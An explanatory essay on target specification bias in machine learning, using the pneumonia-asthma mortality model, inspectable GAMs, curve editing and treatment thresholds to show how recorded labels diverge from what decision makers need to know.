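# Inspecting what a model has learned to find out how its labels became biased

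## What labels record and what an inspectable model shows

Supervised machine learning builds a prediction rule from past cases. Developers gather records in which every case has some inputs (a patient's age, blood pressure, medical history) and a label, the recorded outcome they want the model to predict, such as a death, a diagnosis code or a vote. A training program then adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Hospitals use these models to help rank patients for beds and tests. Public agencies use them to screen reports of child neglect and to identify jobseekers who need support.

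Every such dataset results from a chain of real events and decisions, including which patients to test, which to admit, how aggressively to treat them and which billing code to enter. This chain is usually called the data-generating process. A model trained on the records learns correlations created by that process along with correlations that come from disease itself, and ordinary training does not separate them.

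If people can read those correlations, they may notice one that looks wrong and guess where it came from. Tal, a philosopher at McGill University, argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) that greater transparency is one way to arrive at hypotheses about the processes behind a dataset, because it lets people survey the correlations a model has learned. In Tal's example, a rule-learning program linked asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia, and physicians traced the link to the more aggressive care that patients with asthma received.

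He also cautions that a readable correlation suggests a hypothesis, which people then have to test, and that only somebody who knows the field can say which "what if" bears on the decision at hand. In his example, it would make little sense to allocate resources to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. Patients, physicians, insurers and administrators may also want different things from the same prediction. Where they do, Tal asks for a consultation about the aims of the prediction, which transparency cannot replace.

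### From the target variable to the recorded data

The target variable is the quantity that decision makers want to know, as they would define it, and labels are stand-ins for it. Tal bases his account of how the two relate on metrology, the science of measurement, where long chains of substitutions are normal. For example, the makers of a kitchen scale calibrate it against a metal weight, which approximates the definition of the kilogram through several steps. That definition now uses the Planck constant. The substitutions work because metrologists know how each step relates to the next.

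In supervised learning, the target variable leads to the intended label (the state of affairs that designers mean to capture), then to the actual label, and then to the recorded data. A different error can enter at each step.

Tal's skin-cancer example shows the link that people most easily overlook. A screening tool for skin cancer typically learns from biopsies, with a pathologist's diagnosis of each tissue sample as the label. Even if every diagnosis is correct, early lesions from Black patients may be scarce in the data, because Black patients in the United States tend to be diagnosed at a later stage. The labels then accurately record diagnostic practice, but a physician deciding whom to refer wants to know what diagnosis a patient with these features would have received if practice were equally reliable for Black and white patients.

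| Where the gap lies | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the actual label and the recorded data | Data acquisition error | A clerk enters a positive biopsy as negative |
| Between the intended label and the actual label | Label bias | The biopsy misses a cancer that is present |
| Between the target variable and the intended label | Target specification bias | Every biopsy is right, but some patients get theirs late |
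| The same gap, where the two are different kinds of property | Proxy bias | The cost of care stands in for severity of illness |

Target specification bias is the systematic difference between the target variable and what even accurate labels record. Proxy bias is the special case in which the mismatch is obvious. Designers can correct much of it by choosing a better label, such as measured illness instead of cost. But that label would still record illness as it developed under the care people happened to get. Tal argues that no label can remove this remaining bias, because nobody can collect data from a world in which everyone had the same care.

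The biopsy case is only an illustration. The study Tal cites for the delay concerns mycosis fungoides, a rare skin lymphoma, and he does not estimate how much late diagnosis would distort a screening model. The case also cannot be classified from the dataset alone, because the type of bias depends on what the designers meant their labels to cover. Tal counts an unrepresentative sample as a cause of label bias, so the absence of early lesions could count as label bias if the designers meant to cover every lesion in the population. If they meant to cover only the lesions that doctors biopsied, the same absence is target specification bias.

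Other papers define these terms differently, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which was tested on models of hospital readmission, defines label bias as the use of a biased proxy for the ideal target, which Tal calls proxy bias. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) use "proxy" to mean an input that reveals a protected attribute, as a first name on a résumé reveals gender. From here on, the terms have Tal's meanings.

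### Two different expected values

The gap between label and target can be written mathematically. X is a patient's recorded features, and Y is the recorded outcome. T is 1 if the patient received some intervention and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with the intervention and Y(0) is the outcome without it, though only one of them happens.

A model that learns from records in the ordinary way estimates

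E[Y | X],

the expected recorded outcome among people with features X, under whatever decisions were made about them. The decision maker wants

E[Y(t) | X],

the expected outcome with the intervention held fixed at some value t for everyone. When the outcome is death, the first quantity is risk under actual care and the second is risk under equal care. Tal draws the same contrast as a pair of causal diagrams. In the actual world, a patient's features affect both the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome too. In the world the physician is asking about, features no longer influence treatment.

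Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients with a chronic condition get intensive care, and that 20% of such patients die without it and 5% die with it, regardless of which patients receive it. Then 40 of the 800 die and 40 of the other 200 die, for a recorded death rate of 8%. Among another 1,000 patients who lack the condition and get no intensive care, 100 die, a rate of 10%. A perfect model of these records would put the first group at lower risk, even though its patients would die at twice the rate of the second group without intensive care.

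If treatment was as good as random among patients with the same features, the discrepancy follows a simple rule:

E[Y | X] − E[Y(0) | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

The distortion equals the share of such patients who got the treatment, multiplied by the treatment's average effect on them. Here that is 0.8 times minus 15 percentage points, or minus 12 points, which is the drop from 20% to 8%. The distortion is therefore greatest where the treatment works well and most patients in a group of similar patients get it.

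Analysts can sometimes recover the second quantity from the records. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out the conditions. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and an untreated patient's recorded outcome must be the outcome that patient would have without treatment. Among people with the same recorded features, treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared without it, a condition that statisticians call conditional ignorability. Finally, there must be some untreated people of every kind for which the model will make predictions. Given all this,

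E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0],

and it is enough to train the model on untreated cases alone. A second route trains on weighted cases: each untreated person counts in inverse proportion to the chance of going untreated, so that where one such patient in four went without treatment, each of those stands in for four.

Conditional ignorability is the most important assumption here, and it cannot be confirmed from the records, because they never contain Y(0) for anyone who was treated. Suppose physicians sent patients to intensive care partly because they looked grey and short of breath, and nobody wrote that down. The untreated patients would then be healthier than their recorded features suggest, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* argues that predictions about hypothetical treatment need stronger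 assumptions than predictions about recorded outcomes and are harder to evaluate. The paper pairs a database of ordinary care with a randomized trial of the same treatment.

Somebody also has to choose which treatment, t, "equal care" refers to. Tal mentions outcomes under one treatment, under another, and under none, and each defines a different target. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how the choice depends on the decision. An agency that hands out extra help wants to know how people would fare without it. A court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know what would happen if the defendant were released.

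The same paper uses an umbrella term, "target variable bias", that sounds like Tal's but is broader. It covers five things: error in measuring the outcome, the effects of past interventions, outcomes that are missing for some decisions, past decisions that favoured some kinds of people over others, and unrecorded factors that influenced both decision and outcome. Tal's concept is closest to the second. Both papers appeared in the summer of 2023, but Tal classifies the problem by the link of the chain where the mismatch arises, while Guerdan and colleagues classify it by statistical cause. Their scheme is more useful for choosing a correction, since each cause needs a different one. Tal's is better suited to asking what would still be wrong if the data were flawless, though Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment for this. In the "Oracle Test", from the statistician Alexandra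 Chouldechova and her co-authors, one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain.

### Why more data does not reveal the gap

Developers usually judge a model on cases they kept out of training. They compute an error for each case and take the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this average can support. For a model f and an error measure ℓ, it estimates

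R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the error to expect on new cases from the same source. With more test cases the estimate gets closer to R(f). But R(f) contains Y, the recorded outcome, and Y(0) appears nowhere in it. A million further records would pin down ever more precisely how well the model predicts what that hospital's records will contain.

Fitting the labels more closely can even make a model's predictions worse. In the invented example, a model that gave the chronically ill patients a 20% risk would answer the physician's question correctly, but it would score worse on held-out records than a model that gave them 8%. Tal calls the usual standard the "label-matching conception of accuracy". Under this standard, a model is perfectly accurate if and only if it reproduces every label in the test data, so the gap between label and target does not count as error.

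His main comparison is with atomic clocks. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from a caesium atom undisturbed by gravity, magnetic fields, heat or other atoms. No laboratory can provide such an atom. More than a dozen primary clocks around the world approximate it under slightly different conditions, so they tick at slightly different rates. Each clock has a systematic error, one that stays constant or varies predictably when the measurement is repeated. Running the same clock for longer does not expose this error, because the disturbance is present throughout. Metrologists instead build a theoretical model of the clock and run experiments on the clock itself. For instance, they vary the density of the caesium atoms and infer what the frequency would be at zero density. The uncertainty of that inference becomes part of the clock's stated uncertainty.

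A hospital that gives certain patients extra care this year will probably do so next year, and its new records will carry the same pattern. Tal adds that different labels, other measures of fit or a generic fairness criterion that equalizes performance across groups would not uncover the bias in the pneumonia case either. He goes further in his summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, saying that the bias tends to grow more pronounced as data quality improves. This is plausible because random recording errors weaken every pattern in the data, including the misleading ones, and correcting those errors strengthens the misleading patterns too.

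The comparison with clocks is less close when it comes to intervention. Metrologists can change the density of the atoms in a clock, but physicians cannot, as Tal acknowledges, withhold care from people who need it to see how many would die. Medicine therefore has to rely more on inference and outside knowledge. Metrologists can also compare one clock with others, while a developer with records from only one hospital has no equivalent comparison to make.

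### How analysts choose targets in practice

Several later papers discuss the same gap under other names. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, say that counterfactual outcomes are the right thing to estimate in typical problems where predictions guide how resources are allocated. The research programme AlgoSoc describes a study of published designs for clinical tools that suffer from "target variable invalidity", intended to find out why people design and build them.

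Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and looked for an acceptable target to predict, whereas textbook measurement starts with a concept and then collects data to fit it. They weighed a target's validity against its simplicity, portability and predictability and the resources it required, and they sometimes switched targets when the first proved too hard to predict. But preferring predictable labels does not protect against labels that reflect a hospital's routines, since regular routines can make a recorded outcome easy to predict.

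Zhang and Coston ran a more direct test by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training. In all three settings, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, and the goal was to predict what would happen without the intervention. When the prompt gave only the general setting and a description of the data, the six models in the first round, in August 2026, wrote suitable code in 36 of 180 responses for job training and in none for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models wrote suitable code in 34 of 150 responses for child welfare, 3 of 150 for healthcare and 117 of 150 for job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training result is partly due to that dataset being well known in the causal inference literature.

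Then they added a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions. The newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, although the prompt still did not name the target. Those models could evidently already use the technique but had lacked the cue to do so, as one would expect from Tal's insistence on domain knowledge.

Without the added description, 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare responses pointed out the problem but left it uncorrected in the code. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models produced the right code every time, but only 21% of the responses named any assumption that the method needs. Zhang and Coston graded the code without running it, mostly using another language model whose grades they checked against their own, so the figures cover the choice of method but not whether the programs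 worked.

### Models that people can read directly

An inspectable model is one in which a person can directly read the learned relation between each input and the prediction. A short list of if-then rules qualifies. So does the generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve per input. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

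The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of its odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not). On the right, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a function of a single input. The training program shapes each function to fit the data, so it may bend, jump or run flat. A plot of f₁ against x₁ is a risk curve. If x₁ is age, the curve shows how much each age adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. Developers usually shift the curves so that each averages zero over the training data, so a point above zero means higher risk than average for that input.

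Log-odds are convenient because contributions add, but they are hard to interpret without converting them to probabilities. Suppose the constant and every input except age add up to −2.2 for a patient. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^2.2), or about 10%. If the patient's age contributes +0.7, the total rises to −1.5 and the probability to about 18%. Adding 0.7 always roughly doubles the odds, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

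Strict addition has a cost. It cannot express the possibility that a high temperature matters more in an old patient than in a young one. Developers can allow for this with pairwise terms,

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where each extra function depends on two inputs together. A reader can still take in such a term as a coloured grid, with one input along each side. Terms in three or more inputs are much harder to draw, and developers generally stop at two.

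Many other models, including most neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by looking at the formula. For these, researchers often compute a post hoc explanation, a summary produced after training to suggest what the model used. One common form is a heat map that highlights parts of an X-ray. These summaries are calculated separately from the model and can describe it incorrectly. A GAM's curves, by contrast, are the model itself, so anyone can get its prediction by reading the values off the plots and adding them to the constant. Grote (2023) discusses the case for building medical models to be readable from the start under the name "interpretability by design".

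Tal's example doesn't fit either description neatly, because the first model his paper discusses was a neural network, while the rule about asthma came from a different, readable program that learned from the same records. Nobody had inspected the network, so the rule was evidence about the data, from which one could only infer that the network had probably learned the same thing. This limitation matters little for finding out how the labels arose, because that is a question about the data.

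Tal says in his summary that target specification bias affects readable and opaque models alike, though people commonly mistake it for a problem of transparency. A GAM fitted to hospital deaths estimates risk under the care patients actually received, and its curves show how much each input contributes to that estimate. When two inputs rise and fall together, as age and number of past admissions may, the training program can split their combined effect between the two curves in more than one way with almost the same fit, so the exact shape of either curve deserves some caution. When a curve falls where a physician would expect it to rise, the plot alone cannot show whether the cause is the disease, a treatment that such patients receive, or how the hospital came to record the value.

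## Pneumonia deaths and patients with asthma

The asthma example that Tal discusses comes from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which brought together physicians and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to work on the cost of hospital care. In the early 1990s, American physicians varied widely in how many pneumonia patients they admitted. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, attributed part of this variation to uncertainty about how ill patients were on arrival. The researchers on the project wanted a model that would identify the patients who could safely take their antibiotics at home.

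### The rule about asthma

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the records the team used, which covered 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The label was death in hospital within 60 days, from any cause. It therefore included deaths from heart attacks on the ward and counted patients who died after going home as alive, although later accounts call it "death from pneumonia".

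Everyone in the file was an inpatient, so the records didn't show how patients fared at home. Cooper and colleagues state openly that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. In the notation used earlier, they could estimate E[Y | X] among inpatients, but they needed E[Y(home) | X]. They write that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomizing the clinicians instead, so that only some would have the model's advice.

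The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights. Another was a rule learner, which searched the records for plausible if-then rules, for example that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood was at low risk. A second program then chose a subset of these rules. When the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, the system added up the strengths of the rules behind each prediction and chose the prediction with the larger total. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner in detail.

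Users could also tell the second program how much worse it was to call a dying patient low-risk than to call a survivor high-risk. When both mistakes counted equally, the rules put 99% of test patients in the low-risk group, and 9.8% of that group died. When the first mistake counted 30 times as much, the rules put 35% of test patients in the low-risk group, and 1% of that group died, roughly the death rate the physicians were prepared to accept.

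The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist on the project, says in his talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably paid more attention to their breathing, sought help sooner, and went straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. If these differences lowered their death rate below that of other patients, a model trained on deaths might recommend sending patients with asthma home.

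Since the rule came from a separate program, the team could only infer that the neural network had learned the same pattern. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) write that the network had "certainly" learned it, but the slides for another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), say "probably".

The team could have tested the inference by giving the network pairs of invented patients who differed only in asthma and comparing the predictions. No published account mentions such a test, and the test would have settled only the question about asthma. The team worried more about patterns that nobody had thought to check for. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. With no way to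 look for such patterns, the team set the network aside and used logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. The logistic model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

Neither of the project's papers from the 1990s mentions the asthma rule, so the story depends on what Caruana and his co-authors wrote some twenty years later. Their version also makes the sacrifice in accuracy look larger than it was. The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not:

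AUC = P( f(X₁) > f(X₀) ),

where X₁ and X₀ are the features of the two patients, f is the predicted risk, and ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.86 to 0.77 on one of the project's datasets, but by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes the second, smaller dataset that produced the wider gap. Logistic regression scored 0.83 on this dataset when trained on 800 or 1,200 patients, but 0.77 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the team selected its inputs. The rule learner scored 0.85 on the same test, which was not significantly worse than the network. The team could therefore have had a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy.

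### What the curves showed in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and trained a GAM on their data. It had one term for each of the 46 inputs plus ten pairwise terms, which the training program picked from 1,035 possible pairs. They trained it 100 times on resampled versions of the data and used the spread of the results to draw error bars around each curve. For comparison, they also trained a random forest and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

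| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| GAM with single-input terms only | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The readable GAMs scored highest, but the best model put only between one and two more pairs of patients per hundred in the right order than the worst. The scores don't measure the asthma problem, because AUC also compares predictions with the recorded deaths.

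The GAM had learned the asthma pattern too. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk of death, two patterns the team had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and said both terms needed further investigation. In the 2017 talk and slides, Caruana lists heart disease where the paper has chronic lung disease. The paper plots a curve for congestive heart failure but does not comment on it.

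The 1997 description of the data complicates both guesses. Cooper and colleagues list the chest-pain input as *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. An analyst who reads "history of chest pain" will think of heart patients who are used to seeing doctors. "Pleuritic chest pain" suggests other explanations, such as a more painful but less deadly type of pneumonia.

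Another input counts how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma and chronic lung disease, a patient has. Asthma therefore also raises a patient's count, which may add back some of the risk that the asthma term subtracts. Part of the dip in the asthma plot could arise because it compares these patients with others who have the same number of conditions, some of which, like cancer, are far more dangerous. The model's full estimate of asthma's effect on risk is the sum of the two terms.

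The heart rate curve looked odd for a different reason. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, but it barely changed between rates of 40 and 120. This led Caruana and colleagues to check the data, where they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range and 91% had a recorded rate of 0. The staff who transcribed the charts had evidently entered 0 for anything normal. Cooper and colleagues had already reported in a 1997 footnote that the database used 0 both for normal values and for values missing from the medical record.

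Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is also recorded as 0 both for patients who weren't tested and for patients whose results were normal. The risk curve is low at 0, and Caruana and colleagues took this to suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. That may be so, but nobody can tell from this file which of the patients with a 0 were tested.

The curve for age, the most discussed, is flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, climbs slowly until the mid-sixties, and then rises quickly to about +0.35 at age 86. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, and falls again after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 could reflect retirement, which may change people's activity, insurance and readiness to seek care early. They suggest that the jump at 86 could arise because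 doctors treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not, but add that it could be an artefact of the model. When they fitted a GAM with splines, which are smooth curves, these details disappeared, along with most of the model's advantage over logistic regression. They take this as a sign that the finer detail is probably genuine in general, but it is weaker evidence that either particular jump is genuine.

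### How far anyone tested the explanations

Only the explanation of the heart-rate curve has solid confirmation.

| What the curve showed | Proposed process | Evidence for the process |
|---|---|---|
| No heart rates from 40 to 120, and 91% at 0 | Staff entered normal or missing values as 0 | The raw values and the 1997 description of the database |
| Lower risk with asthma | Earlier and more intensive care | The judgement of the project's doctors |
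| Lower risk with chest pain or chronic lung disease | The same, by analogy | None reported |
| Jump at 67 | Retirement, change of insurance | Fairly narrow error bars, which support the jump but not the cause |
| Jump at 86 | Doctors treat the oldest patients differently | None reported, and the error bars are wider |
| Fall after 100 | Overfitting, or unusually hardy survivors | Very few patients, and error bars that also fit a flat line |

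The asthma explanation has been stated with more certainty as it has been retold. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care and that this care lowered their risk. In the 2017 talk, the doctors only say "probably". Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, write that Caruana and his co-authors "checked the data" before reaching their conclusion, but the 2015 paper reports no such check. The study data could not have supported one, because the 46 inputs include nothing about treatment.

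Researchers could have used the project's second dataset to test whether more intensive care explained the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. It followed 2,287 patients and recorded asthma, admission to intensive care, the reason for that admission and the cost of the stay. A reasonable start would have been to compare how often patients with and without asthma went to intensive care at similar levels of illness, but none of the published accounts reports this comparison.

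Such a comparison matters because the explanation has to account for a large effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 15% of patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward but the records show 9%. If half of them went to intensive care, and those patients were no sicker than the rest, intensive care must have cut their death rate from 15% to 3% to lower the overall rate by 6 points. If only a quarter went, intensive care couldn't explain the whole difference, because it would have had to save more patients than were going to die. A low share would therefore mean that something else also lowered the death rate, such as the earlier arrival that the doctors also mentioned.

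Admission to hospital cannot by itself explain the pattern, since everyone in the file was admitted, but it could have affected which patients the file included. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but sent similar people without asthma home, the inpatients with asthma would have been less ill on arrival. To the extent that the other inputs failed to capture this difference, they would have died less often than otherwise similar patients even if the hospital had treated everyone identically. The pattern would still result from the doctors' caution, but mainly through whom they admitted rather than through the benefit of treatment.

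Caruana and colleagues are more careful about curves in general than about asthma. They warn against reading the plots causally and list five possible sources for a feature such as the jumps in the age curve:

- overfitting, where the model has learned noise
- correlation with other inputs
- interaction with other inputs
- correlation or interaction with something that nobody measured
- a real phenomenon, such as retirement or a change of insurer

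Analysts can investigate the first three with data of the same kind. They can retrain the model on fresh or resampled patients to see whether the feature persists, as the paper suggests for the jump at 86, or add and remove inputs and watch how the curve changes. The fourth requires outside information, as the asthma explanation does, because the file didn't include treatment. Even a jump that survives retraining could have several causes. Weld and Bansal wonder whether doctors treat patients less aggressively from 86 and more aggressively again from 100, which would fit the same age curve as well as the other explanations do.

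### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to delete the asthma term. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues did this with a physician on their team. They used GAM Changer, a program they built for editing risk curves on screen. Two patients who differ only in the asthma input then get the same prediction. Deleting the term therefore means assuming that asthma makes no difference to risk once the other inputs are known. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit and accept that asthma may actually raise the risk.

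Deleting the asthma term after training is different from leaving asthma out of the data beforehand. If asthma is missing from the data, training can assign part of its effect to correlated inputs, such as wheezing. The predictions would then stay partly lowered, with the effect spread over several curves where nobody would recognize it. Caruana therefore advises developers to keep inputs like asthma in the model during training and edit them afterwards.

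A developer can also redraw a term, for example so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but it is hard to know by how much. The records can't be used to estimate the increase because they caused the model's error, so the figure has to come from a physician's judgement or another study.

Wang and colleagues replaced the age curve's jump at 86 with a straight line from 81 to 87, because they feared that people just below the jump would miss out on care. They also flattened the curve above 100 so that the oldest patients would no longer appear to be at lower risk than slightly younger ones. This second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. In a sample of 5,000 patients, it affected 28, disproportionately women, and changed two correct predictions of survival into incorrect predictions of death.

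Both edits assume that risk should not drop or jump at particular ages, and that overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it. If the jump at 86 did come from doctors giving older patients less treatment, replacing it with a straight line also removed evidence of this from the curve. GAM Changer keeps a history of every edit, so somebody who looks there can still find that evidence.

After each change, the program also reports the model's accuracy in predicting the recorded outcomes. Correctly repairing the asthma term should slightly lower that accuracy, so a small drop doesn't show whether an edit was good or bad. One of the seven data scientists who tried the program warned, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected trends, but choosing a model that way also depends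 on someone's expectations.

Wang and colleagues edited a second medical model, built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its label was whether a child was treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so the label directly recorded doctors' decisions. Predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F (about 39.4 to 40 °C). The team had no physiological explanation and suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever-lowering drugs would work, which pushed some treatments outside the period that the label covered. They flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were. As with asthma, they acted on a plausible guess about how patients were treated and reported no test of it. A wrong guess does less damage here, because the edit mainly leads doctors to check a few more feverish children.

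Other repairs change the outcome that the model learns to predict. Caruana and colleagues mention a crude version as an option for the neural network, which is to relabel every patient with asthma as having died, but they object that this confuses care with death. After this relabelling, the network would rate these patients as high-risk, but its output would no longer be a probability of dying.

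Cooper and colleagues made a more considered change in their 2005 paper, using the second dataset. It came from five institutions and included people treated at home. They predicted a "dire outcome", which meant any of the following:

- death within 30 days
- a first admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, for respiratory or cardiac arrest, or for shock
- a severe complication from a long list, such as a new stroke or kidney trouble that required dialysis

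They do not discuss asthma. Their stated reason was that doctors deciding where to treat someone worry about more than death. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, and 45 of those survived. For 27 of them, the only dire event was admission to intensive care.

This new label would correct part of the asthma problem. If the label is death, a patient with asthma who goes into respiratory failure, enters intensive care and recovers counts as a good outcome and lowers the predicted risk for asthma. Under the 2005 definition, the same patient counts as a bad outcome. But if doctors send someone to intensive care as a precaution, and the care prevents any complication, that person still counts as a good outcome, and the model will learn that such patients are at low risk. The label is also reliable only if an admission for one of the listed reasons reflects how ill the patient was. If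 doctors are quicker to record respiratory failure in patients with asthma, the model could instead overestimate the risk for asthma.

In the 2005 paper, the three models that selected their own inputs (the rule learner, the logistic regression and one of the Bayesian models) all left out asthma, which hints that the asthma pattern had weakened. But the training set was about a sixth the size of the earlier one, and the patients, hospitals and label had all changed, so asthma's absence is weak evidence about the label in particular.

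The new label still relied on the original assumption that patients treated in hospital would have done just as well at home. The best neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues had to make the assumption for the 132 of these patients who had been in hospital. They argue that it is easier to believe for patients at such low risk, but that reasoning would fail for a patient with asthma whose predicted risk was low because of the hospital's care. They estimated that these recommendations would save $1.479 billion a year across the United States, though they stressed that the figure was preliminary.

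Another approach is to give the model the information it lacks. Weld and Bansal propose adding an input for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist, and expect a retrained model to then show asthma as harmful. This would work only if specialist visits accounted for most of the difference in care. Hospital treatment would explain the deaths better, but nobody knows what it will be when the patient arrives, so the model would have to predict the outcome under each possible treatment.

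In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned to use the second dataset for models that predicted outcomes separately for treatment at home and in hospital. Such models would come much closer to answering a doctor's question about whether to admit a patient, provided that the recorded inputs captured why doctors admitted some patients and sent others home. In the 2005 paper, however, the team trained the neural network to predict the place of treatment and the use of intensive care as extra outcomes, because this improved its predictions of dire outcomes. The network learned from the hospitals' decisions without separating the effects of those decisions from the effects of the illness.

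Whether the model needs repair depends on who is using it. Caruana points out that the original is better for an insurer who wants to predict how many patients will die in order to set prices and reserves, because the insurer needs to know the risk under the care patients actually receive. The repaired model would lead the insurer to expect too many deaths among patients with asthma. An admitting doctor needs to know what would happen to a patient who went home, so the original model's low risk estimate for patients with asthma could be dangerous. If hospitals acted on that estimate and sent those patients home, the patients would lose the care that kept their death rate low, and the insurer's predictions would become wrong too.

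## Treatment thresholds visible in hospital mortality curves

Caruana and colleagues noticed the odd features of the pneumonia model by looking through its plots. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such features. They look for signs that treatment has affected the recorded outcomes, because the shape of these effects can suggest where doctors start treating too late or too early. Statisticians usually regard such effects as contamination and try to correct for them before drawing conclusions.

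Treatment thresholds cluster at round numbers. Doctors need rules they can remember, so guidelines often recommend acting when a blood test result passes a convenient figure. APACHE II and SOFA, two scoring systems that rate how ill intensive care patients are, both have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. There is no biological reason for a patient's risk to change suddenly at such a figure, so if the recorded death rate changes sharply there, doctors' decisions are a plausible cause.

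### How a threshold leaves a jump or a hump

Suppose the level of some substance in the blood runs from 0 to 100, and a patient's untreated risk of death, in percent, is half that level. With treatment, the risk is 15% at every level. Treatment therefore helps patients whose level is above 30, where the untreated risk exceeds 15%, but the guideline is to treat only at 50 or above.

As in the earlier intensive care example, if treatment is as good as random among patients at the same level, the recorded death rate at that level is the average of the treated and untreated risks, weighted by the share of patients treated. The last two columns of the table give this rate for doctors who follow the guideline exactly and for doctors who use it as a rough guide. In the second case, the share treated rises evenly from 0% at a level of 40 to 100% at 60.

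| Blood level | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Recorded, strict | Recorded, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 40 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 45 | 22.5% | 15% | 22.5% | 20.6% |
| 49 | 24.5% | 15% | 24.5% | 20.2% |
| 50 | 25% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 55 | 27.5% | 15% | 15% | 18.1% |
| 60 | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 70 | 35% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

When doctors follow the treatment threshold strictly, the recorded death rate climbs to almost 25% and then drops abruptly to 15% at the threshold. When they follow it loosely, the rate peaks near 45 and then declines gradually, forming a hump. In both cases, patients at 70 look safer than patients at 45, although 35% of the patients at 70 would die without treatment.

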